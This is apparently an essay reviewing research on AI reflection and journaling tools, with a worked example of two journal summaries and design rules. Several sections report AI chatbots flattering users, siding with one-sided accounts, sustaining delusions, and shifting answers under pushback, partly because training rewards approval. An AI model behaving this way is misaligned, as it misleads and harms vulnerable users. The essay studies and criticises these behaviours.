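An AI model can influence how people describe themselves even when instructed not to steer them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner prefers to stay. After each dilemma, participants rated how closely they resembled people with various values. Before advising on the second dilemma, three groups of 50 talked it through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to support the participant's reasoning without recommending a decision or promoting any values. A fourth group read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations and could not reply to it.

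After the conversations, participants gave personal values more weight relative to social ones than people who had only read. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations and came mainly from values related to personal success and status. It was similar for all three models, and people who rated the AI more favourably did not clearly shift more. The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

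The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time spent thinking about someone's job or ambitions may explain part of the shift. The shift came mostly from higher ratings of personal values, since people's ratings of caring about others hardly changed. Because the dilemmas belonged to strangers, the experiment does not show how people would respond when discussing their own lives.

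Even if a shift disappears before the next task, a tool with a memory could store it as a lasting priority, as ChatGPT did with the request for cheap meals. It would be safer to record a value only after the user has mentioned it on several days, preferably before the tool has raised the subject.

Rahman and colleagues also found that people's written advice shared more words and ideas with their own conversation than with someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. Few copied whole phrases. An AI journal that looks for recurring themes could therefore report its own vocabulary as the user's. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people's descriptions of their own personality moved towards the traits of a chatbot they had talked to. In another they cite, people's confidence in their decisions moved closer to an AI adviser's and stayed there when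 they later decided alone. Some changes in how people see themselves may therefore last longer than the shift in values did.

### Agreement and the certainty of being right

The experiments on sycophancy are the most relevant to users who bring a quarrel to a chatbot. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either tended to take their side or did not. Those who got the sycophantic responses became surer they were right and less willing to take steps to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses as better, trusted the model more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

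The sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to consider that person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this narrowed users' attention to their own side, though this part of the analysis was exploratory. They found the effects across a broad population, not just among vulnerable people or those with little experience of technology. The findings fit Osler's worry that users can mistake their own opinion for a second opinion.

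Both groups talked to an AI model, so the experiments do not show how either kind of conversation compares with a friend's advice or writing in a diary. Agreement from a model that tends to side with the user gave participants little reason to become more certain. Some were probably in the right, though, and a person who has been mistreated may be wise not to apologise.

Cheng and colleagues did not measure rumination, which could decrease or increase. The woman whose manager criticised her report might stop dwelling on her own failings once a chatbot assures her that the criticism was unfair. She might also start dwelling on the manager's failings instead, and return to the chatbot each evening to hear that she is right. A questionnaire about brooding over one's own faults would record the first change as an improvement and could miss the resentment that replaced her self-criticism.

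## What users report and what usage data show

Outside the trials, people choose when to tell a chatbot about their lives, rather than using an AI tool because researchers asked them to. Their accounts and conversation records lack a comparison group, but they can reveal problems that the trials were too short or too small to find.

### How common personal reflection is

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to sort messages people sent to ChatGPT between May 2024 and July 2025, and found that only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection.

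According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time. They sent roughly 2.5 billion messages a day, so 1.9% is still about 48 million messages a day, or 330 million a week. Those could come from about 33 million people (5% of users) sending ten each a week, or from about 3 million sending a hundred each, so we can infer little about the share of people who use ChatGPT this way from the share of messages.

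The 1.9% probably leaves out some reflection, because each message could count towards only one topic. If the woman whose manager criticised her report asks ChatGPT to draft a reply, her request probably counts as writing, even if the conversation turns to why she takes criticism so hard.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a higher figure for its own chatbot. People sought personal guidance in about 6% of 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026. Anthropic counted conversations in which people asked what they should do, including about money and careers, so the figure doesn't show that Claude's users reflect three times as much as ChatGPT's. Someone who wrote about her childhood without asking for advice would not be counted. Relationships accounted for 12% of the guidance conversations, or about 0.7% of the whole sample. Claude's users are also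 a small part of the population. In three surveys that Epoch AI ran with Ipsos in spring 2026, 3 to 4% of US adults had used Claude in the past week.

Surveys that count people instead of messages produce much larger shares. Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, cite a survey in which 24% of American adults said they had used an LLM for mental health support. In their own survey of Belgian psychology students, 73 of 181 (40%) had done so, but 50 of the 73 did it rarely and none did it every day. Such occasional use would explain how a large share of people can produce a small share of messages.

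Forty-two of the 73 students were or had been in therapy, and 35 of them had not told their therapist about their chatbot conversations. Half of the 42 had already finished therapy, perhaps before they first used a chatbot, so some may have had nothing to tell. But a therapist who doesn't know about the conversations can't ask whether a client's new explanation of herself came from one.

### When an AI rewrites someone's story

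Interviews can show how people react to an AI's account of them. In *Rewriting the Self*, 28 people, all but one of them graduate students, wrote about a recent stressful experience. They then read a version in which GPT-4o had reworded their negative thoughts more constructively in the first person, and discussed it with a researcher while highlighting, deleting and editing parts of it. The table shows how their ratings on four scales, each from 1 to 5, changed after they read GPT-4o's version.

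| Rating | Average change | People who changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings | −0.61 | 61% |
| How well the text fits who I am now | −1.29 | 68% |
| How well the text fits who I want to be | +0.61 | 54% |
| How much the text feels like mine | −1.93 | 79% |

The AI's version may explain only part of the relief, since people gave their first ratings right after writing about something stressful and there was no comparison group. The loss of ownership is less surprising, since people had not written the new text.

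In the interviews, some participants described the AI's version as a mirror of their own thoughts. One said that because the AI could understand him, his thoughts must be "solid". This is weak evidence that they were, because an LLM can rephrase a bad idea as fluently as a good one. Another participant had written about a past relationship, and the AI's text included the word "beneficial". She had never thought about the relationship that way, and the word helped her reflect on it. She may have gained an insight, or she may have started judging the relationship by a standard that GPT-4o happened to supply.

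Other participants saw a better version of themselves in the text. Some found this motivating, but one compared it to watching themselves act in a television drama and said the positivity made "my dark side seem even darker". A man whose visa status kept him from visiting his family read that he could find ways to stay connected. He called this "empty talk" and said the AI's version made him feel inadequate because he couldn't take the steps it called for.

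A third reaction was to treat the text as advice from someone else, even though it was written in the first person. One participant compared the AI to a stranger, whose praise meant little. Another would have preferred an outside voice and was open to suggestions as long as the AI didn't pretend to be them. The same participant had felt understood when the AI wrote "often" instead of something more absolute, so one person could have more than one of these reactions.

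*Rewriting the Self* suggests that people see an AI's account of them as a reflection when it is close to what they already think, and as an outsider's view when it is not. If so, people will accept familiar interpretations with less scrutiny than unfamiliar ones.

The participants' edits show what an AI's version can lose. One woman had described worrying until the last moment of a stressful experience. She complained that the AI had smoothed over "all the jagged parts I wanted to keep" and given the story a happy ending. Another participant softened a sentence about committing to embrace a unique identity because it sounded too certain.

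These participants had just written their own version, and a researcher was asking them what was wrong with the new one. Someone reading a weekly report has neither advantage and may have forgotten what she wrote on Monday.

Two earlier studies, both led by Taewan Kim and published in 2024, followed people for longer. In one, 24 people kept a journal for ten days with DiaryMate, which offered them AI-written sentences. They used the sentences to look at their experiences from several perspectives, but often preferred the AI's descriptions of emotions to their own. In the other, 28 patients with major depression spent four weeks using MindfulDiary, a chatbot that turned conversations into diary entries. It helped patients record their days in more detail and helped psychiatrists understand the patients' thoughts and daily lives. Unlike most users of commercial tools, these patients had a clinician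 who could notice a misleading entry.

### Asking an AI for a portrait

Some people ask ChatGPT to describe them or their lives and then publish the result. In *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, the philosophers Longo and Kudina (2026) use such cases to argue against the view that algorithms replace introspection. They think people learn about themselves by interpreting and correcting an AI's description of them, often in public.

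One man had to tell the AI that he was a writer, not a photographer, and said the process felt like negotiating his own portrayal. Another said his description "sounded like me without being about me". In a Reddit thread where people shared their results, one user joked that ChatGPT's description of them, which included "empathetic" and "thoughtful", fitted basically everyone on Reddit. Comparing descriptions in this way is an informal test for the Barnum effect, which people can't do if they see only their own report.

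But Longo and Kudina drew their cases from blog posts, opinion pieces and a discussion thread, and people who write about a chatbot's portrait of themselves have probably thought about it more than most users. One user in the thread said ChatGPT "knows me better than my boss". People can also correct some claims far more easily than others. A user knows whether he is a photographer, but he may not know how to answer a claim that he hides behind his work.

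A tool could make its account of a person easier to question by offering several. *The House with a Million Windows* (Kommers, Hemment and colleagues, 2026) describes an interactive story in which users tell a character about an event from their lives, read AI-written variations in different literary styles, and then tell the story again. Users complete a questionnaire about narrative identity before and after. Someone who has read several versions of an event has less reason to take any one of them as the truth, though she might just choose the most flattering. Retelling can change a story by itself, so to measure the variations' effect, researchers would need to compare these users with people who tell their story twice without reading any.

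### Being told you have severe depression

More direct evidence about labels comes from apps that give people a depression score. Kang and Reynolds (2024), in *This app said I had severe depression*, analysed 6,253 user reviews of 36 apps for managing depression and identified four themes of unintended harm. The full title quotes a user who received this result and didn't know what to do next.

In *The Association Between App-Administered Depression Assessments and Suicidal Ideation in User Comments*, DeForte, Huang and colleagues found that users mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 9.4% of comments on apps that only assessed depression, but in 2.3% of comments on apps that also had other features. Many apps present their scores with little context, and some use marketing that suggests medical authority they haven't earned.

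The scores may have added to users' distress, but people who are already desperate may be more likely to look for a depression test than for a mood diary. Users of the assessment-only apps were also more often under 18. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to give everyone the same questionnaire and randomly vary whether people saw their score and whether it came with an explanation.

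Even a good questionnaire can also give a person the wrong result. Suppose 10% of an app's users have major depression, and the questionnaire flags 85% of them along with 15% of everyone else. Among 1,000 users, it flags 85 who have depression and 135 who don't, so a flagged user has a 39% chance of having it. If 40% of users have depression, the chance is 79%. The same result should worry a curious visitor less than someone who came to the app after months of low mood, but the app may word it identically for both.

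App reviews can't show how often labels do harm. People who feel strongly about an app are more likely to review it, which could exaggerate the problem, but many who are harmed say nothing. In *Digital mental health technology user and public perspectives*, a British report, most users said they wouldn't report harm from a mental health tool. They didn't know how, expected it to make no difference, or thought it would be too hard while they were struggling. But a 2024 analysis cited by Undark (2025) found that mental health apps could also reduce symptoms of depression and anxiety.

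Tracking symptoms with AI might likewise help some people and harm others. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on how people interact with AI, describes work in which reporting pain by voice made people more aware of how their pain varied and what it was associated with. This awareness could help a patient identify what triggers her headaches, but someone with health anxiety might start watching for every twinge.

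### Daily AI use and depression

In a survey of 20,847 US adults by Roy Perlis and colleagues, people who used AI every day had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *How is AI use connected with depression?* Among those aged 45 to 65, the odds were 50% higher. Daily users also reported more anxiety and irritability.

An increase in odds differs from an increase in percentage. If 20% of other people had at least moderate depression, odds 30% higher would mean that about 25% of daily users did, and odds 50% higher would mean about 27%.

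Depression could also lead people to use AI more. Suppose 10% of people without depression use AI daily. If depression raised that share to 12.6%, the full 30% difference in odds would appear even if AI had no effect on anyone's mood. Someone who can't sleep or has stopped seeing friends has an obvious reason to talk to a chatbot. Unemployment or a divorce could also cause both depression and heavier use.

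Depressive symptoms were highest among people who used AI for personal purposes. This could be because personal conversations with AI make people depressed, or because depressed people seek such conversations. Personal use also includes recipes and holiday plans, so we can learn little from the survey about AI reflection tools in particular. Perlis and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from social media research, in which randomly assigned people stop using social media for a while. A trial could ask some daily users to stop discussing their feelings with AI but keep using it for everything else.

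### Distorted beliefs in Claude conversations

Company records can show what chatbots and users write to each other. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, or in which the user left moral judgments or important personal decisions to Claude. They call these risks "disempowerment potential". Several of the researchers, including Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic.

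About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. About one in 2,100 (0.048%) showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as saying that Claude had opened their eyes. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

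The rate of severe cases is per conversation, so a person's risk depends partly on how many conversations they have. If severe cases were spread evenly across conversations, someone who had 200 a year would have a 14% chance of at least one. But they are probably concentrated among people who often discuss personal matters or are in a crisis, so most people's risk should be much lower and a few people's much higher.

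The rates are also uncertain because the conversations are so rare. If the classifier wrongly labelled just one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but that isn't precise enough to rule out such an error rate. The rates may also be too low, because the initial filter missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations and people who come to believe something false seldom return to say so.

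Distorted beliefs usually involved Claude agreeing with what the user already thought, or giving confident answers about things it couldn't know. Claude rarely invented the beliefs itself. They were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling, but beliefs about the user's own identity and abilities were also common. In some conversations, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. This supports the prediction that ordinary users are more likely to drift towards blaming others than towards judging themselves more harshly.

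Sharma and colleagues found that in most conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, the distortion grew as the exchange went on, as the belief-amplification model predicts. But they had selected these conversations for being risky, so the pattern doesn't show that beliefs usually grow this way. When users asked for moral verdicts, the risk mostly stayed level.

Users gave risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than other conversations. Some later regretted following Claude's advice, especially those who had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written. "It wasn't me," some said. A rating at the end of a chat would have come too early to record this regret.

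Anthropic's analysis of personal guidance from spring 2026 found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. When one person asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer after the person objected. Under similar pressure, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 said that the messages weren't clingy but that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation, an answer the person could check against their own words.

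Chatbots have also reportedly sustained delusions. In 2025, Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the *New York Times* described a Canadian man who became convinced, over three weeks of talking to ChatGPT, that he had made a great mathematical discovery. He began to give up the belief after describing it to another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Sharma and colleagues also found conversations in which Claude told users they were right that they were under surveillance, or that they really were prophets. Case reports can show that such things happen, the order of events, and what the chatbot wrote, but not how common delusions are among users, because nobody counts the people who had similar conversations and stayed well. They also rarely establish the cause, since someone who is becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot for hours because of the illness. The evidence that the chatbot contributed is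 stronger if the delusion fades when the person stops using it and returns when they start again, but doctors often begin treatment just as the conversations stop.

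## What a well-designed reflective assistant would avoid

Claude users gave thumbs-up ratings more often to risky conversations, and companies can use such ratings to train models and to decide which version of a product to keep. An assistant meant to help people understand themselves better would need a different measure of success and some limits on what it tells them.

### How approval can reward the wrong claims

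Developers usually train chatbots partly on human preferences. People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give replies that the second model scores highly. Someone comparing two weekly reports can see at once which is clearer or kinder, but she would have to reread a month of entries to find out which is more accurate, and even that might not settle a claim about causes.

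Training a model on people's preferences can make it almost always give a reply that only a small majority prefer. Suppose 60% of people prefer the neater reply, "You withdraw when criticised", to "You cancelled plans after two of four difficult days" (odds of 1.5 to 1). In a common form of this training, the model maximises its predicted score minus a penalty, of strength *β*, for departing from its earlier behaviour. Training that fully achieves this goal multiplies the original odds of the neater reply by 1.5^(1/*β*). If the model first gave each reply half the time and *β* is 0.1, the new odds are about 58 to 1, so it gives the neater reply 98% of the time.

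In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable. It later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably helped weaken the training that kept sycophancy in check. ChatGPT's memory had made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Designing for engagement also encourages dramatic reports. If a company keeps whichever weekly report brings more users back, it will probably choose one suggesting a hidden wound over one explaining that five entries are too few to show anything.

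Cheng and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that people prefer replies that take their side. We can only infer that training on approval also makes claims about a person's patterns neater or more dramatic. A company may lose customers if its reports keep proving wrong, and developers can train against the problem. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), this work reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80%. That work concerned distress, though, and a kind, safe reply can still misdescribe someone's character.

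Developers could reward accuracy more directly by hiding the last two weeks of a volunteer's journal, having a model state a pattern from the earlier entries, and checking whether that pattern predicts the hidden ones. The model would earn a reward for "You withdraw when criticised" only if the hidden entries showed that the volunteer cancelled more plans after criticism than on other days. She must not see the claim before she writes those entries, because it might change what she writes.

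### Six things to avoid

The table rates the evidence for each rule. "Strong" means several experiments found the harm itself. "Weak" means the direct evidence is limited or comes from a rather different setting, and "inferred" means the rule rests mainly on reasoning.

| Avoid | Do instead | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait or diagnostic labels the user didn't ask for | Describe what happened and how often | After a workshop on ADHD, more young adults without the condition thought they had it | Weak |
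| Repeated "why" questions in a low mood | Ask about one event and a next step, or suggest a break | In three experiments, low-mood students felt worse after dwelling on themselves than after distraction | Strong |
| Summaries that ignore missing good days | State how many days have no entry | If people write more often on bad days, their journals overstate how common those days are | Inferred |
| Bringing up old distress unasked | Let the user choose the topic | Personal worries raised rumination sharply in a task designed to do so | Weak |
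| Claims without the entries behind them | Give dates, quotations and exceptions | People with insomnia benefited more when they worked out their own errors from their data | Weak |
| Writing the user's interpretation for her | Ask for her account first | People who accepted more AI text felt less ownership of their writing | Weak |

Even the strong rating has limits. Only some of the items in those experiments asked "why", none of the experiments used an AI tool, and the effects lasted minutes. The evidence from trials of concrete thinking supports asking about particular events instead of asking "why", but participants in those trials learned concrete thinking as a skill over weeks.

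Some of the rules also conflict. A tool that quotes the entries behind a claim may bring back the distress they describe, so it could list the dates instead and let the user decide whether to open the text. Asking for mood ratings at random times would help fill in the missing days, but some people find frequent monitoring upsetting. A tool that always waits for the user's own account will be little help to someone who opened it because she was stuck.

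### One month, two summaries

Suppose the woman whose manager criticised her report writes five entries in March:

- **3 March:** "Barely slept. My manager tore into my report. Skipped Priya's dinner."
- **6 March:** "More criticism, this time of my slides. Went to Sam's for dinner and had fun."
- **12 March:** "Quiet day at work, but I was shattered. Cancelled climbing."
- **19 March:** "She sent my budget back covered in comments. Rang my sister and we laughed about it."
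- **24 March:** "Awake since four. She snapped at me over the deadline. Told Priya I couldn't come out."

A poor summary might read:

> You withdraw when criticised. Harsh words from your manager repeatedly made you withdraw this month, which suggests an avoidant style rooted in a fear of rejection. But you are also deeply self-aware, and seeing this pattern is the first step towards healing.

She might well like this. It explains a bad month in one sentence and compliments her for accepting the explanation. But it leaves out Sam and her sister, and nothing in the entries mentions a fear of rejection. A better summary might read:

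> You wrote on 5 of the 22 days from 3 to 24 March, so this may not describe the whole period. Four entries mention criticism at work. On two of those days you cancelled plans with Priya ("Skipped Priya's dinner", 3 March; "Told Priya I couldn't come out", 24 March). On the other two you had dinner at Sam's (6 March) and rang your sister (19 March). You also cancelled climbing on 12 March, after a quiet day at work. Criticism may make you want to be alone, or you may have cancelled because you were tired, which you mentioned on all three days you cancelled. Does either explanation fit? What do you think was different about 6 and 19 March?

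The final questions direct her to the exceptions, not just to the evenings that fit.

Tiredness matches the cancellations better than criticism does, since she cancelled on only two of the four days with criticism and on the one day without it. But five entries can't establish either explanation. If tiredness had nothing to do with cancelling, the three tired days would still match the three cancelled days one time in ten. A tool searching for explanations among seven unrelated factors, each mentioned on three of the five days, would have about a 52% chance of finding at least one perfect match. She may also mention tiredness mainly on days when she needs an excuse.

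The better summary is more than twice as long, so she may skim it, and it still gives her two explanations before she has offered one. With so few entries, the tool could reasonably list the events without suggesting an explanation.

### A system that leaves the interpretation to its users

*Breaking Negative Cycles* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that helps people move from reflecting on a problem to acting on it. For 15 days, 20 people recorded voice entries about a recurring regret or unmet wish. Every five days they read the transcripts, wrote down what they could have done differently, listed obstacles and made "if-then" plans, such as pausing before replying if a disagreement starts. The system did not interpret their entries. The researchers plan to add AI help with alternatives and plans in a larger study.

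Half of the participants were randomly assigned one general prompt for each step. The others had prompts based on psychologist James Gross's five ways to regulate emotion: choosing a situation, changing it, shifting attention, reinterpreting the situation, and managing one's response. This guided group wrote about twice as many plans per session (6.5 against 3.3) and carried out roughly one more in each five-day period. They may have written more plans because they had more blanks to fill, so the number carried out is the more useful result, although it relies on self-reports.

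Coping flexibility, the ability to notice that a way of coping isn't working and try another, improved across the two groups. The trial had no untreated group, so the system may not have caused the improvement. Questionnaire scores did not differ significantly between the two sets of prompts, but with ten people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real difference.

Kim and colleagues did not measure rumination, and they excluded people with psychiatric conditions that might interfere with taking part. In interviews, one person in the guided group noticed that they had been "fixating on one moment", while one in the other group said, "I often repeated myself." This fits the idea that structure helps people avoid getting stuck on the same thoughts, though two remarks are weak evidence.

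A question can also easily imply an answer. One of the general prompts was about what "within you" most held you back, which implies that the obstacle is internal. That was more reasonable in the study, because the researchers had chosen people who thought they had some control over their problem, but a user with a bullying manager could take it as a reason to blame herself.

### A system that offers several inner voices

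*InnerPond* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) takes almost the opposite approach by having an AI model suggest many accounts of a person at once. It draws on Dialogical Self Theory, which views the self as a set of positions, such as "I as dreamer" and "I as fearful", that can talk to one another.

Seventeen young South Koreans who were choosing between two careers filled in questionnaires about their personality, values and plans. A Claude model used their answers to write roughly ten inner voices for each person, with names such as "Myself, Seeking Stability". The voices appeared as lotus leaves on a pond. In a two-hour session, participants could add, edit, delete and rearrange the voices, talk to one, or have two talk to each other and step in as a mediator.

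Participants often accepted what the model had written. Nine of the 17 kept every voice, though all of them answered questions that added detail, and 12 people added voices of their own. One woman objected that a voice called "Longing for the Prestige of Professorship" overstated her motives, since she merely thought being a professor was an honourable job. Another participant at first rejected a voice called "Lacking Expertise", but after talking to it he decided he might have an anxiety he had never had time to notice.

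He may have discovered something true, or a persistent chatbot may have talked him into it. The study cannot show which, because the researchers set out to explore people's experiences and did not test whether the voices were accurate. Of the 16 participants interviewed two weeks later, many described lasting insights, and some had begun to judge jobs by whether they suited their values. But the study had no comparison group, and thinking hard about a career for two hours might have had the same effect.

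Jeon and colleagues identify two problems that matter for any AI journal. Voices that closely matched how people already saw themselves sometimes reinforced tentative or limiting views. Negative voices could also become repetitive. One kept "circling around anxiety and hesitation", as a participant put it, and another left someone drained. A chatbot that faithfully plays a person's anxious side may reinforce her brooding.

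Several voices are better than one if they stop a user from settling on the first explanation. But when one model writes ten voices from one set of questionnaires, they are not independent opinions. All the leaves also started at the same size, so a passing worry looked as important as a lifelong value. One participant took an unfamiliar voice more seriously because of this.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

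Many people reflect with general chatbots, whose behaviour depends partly on rules that their developers publish. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude. OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values around which the company reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

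Anthropic wants Claude to consider people's long-term interests and to avoid encouraging reliance they would not endorse on reflection. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI's value of care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Spec's warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". Both companies' stated policies therefore reject chasing approval for its own sake.

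Both also aim to leave decisions about a user's own life to the user. Under OpenAI's rules, a model may point out that a user might regret an angry email, but it must not treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. The earlier *Model Spec* (2025) aimed to maximise users' autonomy and their ability to customise the tool. The new version also aims to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An AI journal that wrote all of a user's interpretations at her request would respect her autonomy in the earlier sense but might weaken this ability.

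Anthropic asks Claude to be no more confident than the evidence allows, and not to give vague answers just to placate people. OpenAI asks its models to be truthful about what they know and how uncertain they are. In August 2026, it clarified how they should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). That guidance could apply when a user asks how to live with an "avoidant personality" that nobody has diagnosed.

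OpenAI's published rules on memory are more detailed. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that models should not use a memory merely because it is available, or turn a one-off request into a lasting preference. Models should also distinguish what the user said from what the model inferred, and fully and accurately answer questions about how they used such information. When a matter is unclear or sensitive, they should state their assumption or ask. These rules would prohibit some of the notes that Dash and colleagues found in ChatGPT's older memory, but OpenAI concedes that the models people use do not yet fully follow the Spec. Anthropic's constitution has no comparable section on memories of users, though Anthropic also gives Claude more specific guidelines.

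Neither company's rules appear to cover how much evidence a model needs before it tells someone what she is like, or whether it must mention exceptions and days without entries. OpenAI's distinction between statements and inferences comes closest, but a model could correctly label "you fear rejection" as an inference and still have no good reason to make it. General honesty rules should discourage that, but they don't settle whether a model should volunteer a plausible interpretation that could change the user's view of herself, or wait until she has tried to form her own. That question would be a useful addition to the Spec, because Mowshowitz complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases.

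### When caution does harm

A tool that withholds a real pattern can delay a diagnosis. In endometriosis, tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body, often causing severe pain around periods. A British parliamentary inquiry in 2020 surveyed more than 10,000 people with the condition and found that diagnosis took eight years on average. Many patients track their symptoms, partly to show a doctor a record rather than rely on memory. If a tool detected that a user's pain followed her cycle but didn't tell her, to avoid making her anxious, it could prolong the delay.

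The tool can follow the rule against unrequested diagnoses and still point out a possible illness. Suppose she records her pain every day for four months. The tool could tell her that she had pelvic pain on 16 of 20 period days but only 5 of the other 92, that endometriosis is one possible cause, and that the record is worth showing to a doctor. It should not tell her that she has endometriosis. A confident psychological claim could also delay her diagnosis, such as telling her that her body was "holding stress" because she often mentioned work on painful days.

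How sure a tool should be before it speaks depends on the costs of each mistake. If *p* is the chance that a pattern reflects a real illness, *M* the harm of missing it and *F* the harm of a false alarm, mentioning the pattern is better when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing the illness is 20 times worse than an unnecessary appointment, the tool should mention the illness whenever its probability, *p*, is above about 5%. A claim like "You fear rejection" needs a much higher threshold. Waiting another month to make it usually does little harm, while a person may believe a false claim for years because no scan or blood test can refute it. The same reasoning favours raising possible signs of mania early and danger immediately.

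Too much caution can also be paternalistic. Adults are entitled to interpretations that may turn out to be wrong, and they already get them from friends and horoscopes. *Claude's Constitution* describes excessive caution as a risk just as real as harm or dishonesty. This objection is strongest when the tool has already inferred something about the user. If a stored note such as "withdraws when criticised" affects its advice, hiding the note gives the user less control than showing it would. So most of the six rules should govern what a tool volunteers. When a user asks directly what it has inferred about her, it should tell her and show her the evidence.

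Some people want a blunt reading, and a tool can give one without overstating what it knows. "You cancelled on Priya twice in three weeks" is blunter than most friends would be, and the user can check it. "You're a bad friend" is harsher but less informative. It is harder to decide how the tool should respond when someone asks for the harsh version late on a terrible evening. If she is depressed, Swann's research suggests that the request may be part of the problem, but refusing it would mean overruling an adult about her own life. One compromise is to let users decide on an ordinary day how blunt the tool should be on a bad one, and to have any later change take effect after a night's delay. Researchers would need to test whether people keep to that choice or open another chatbot that will answer at once.
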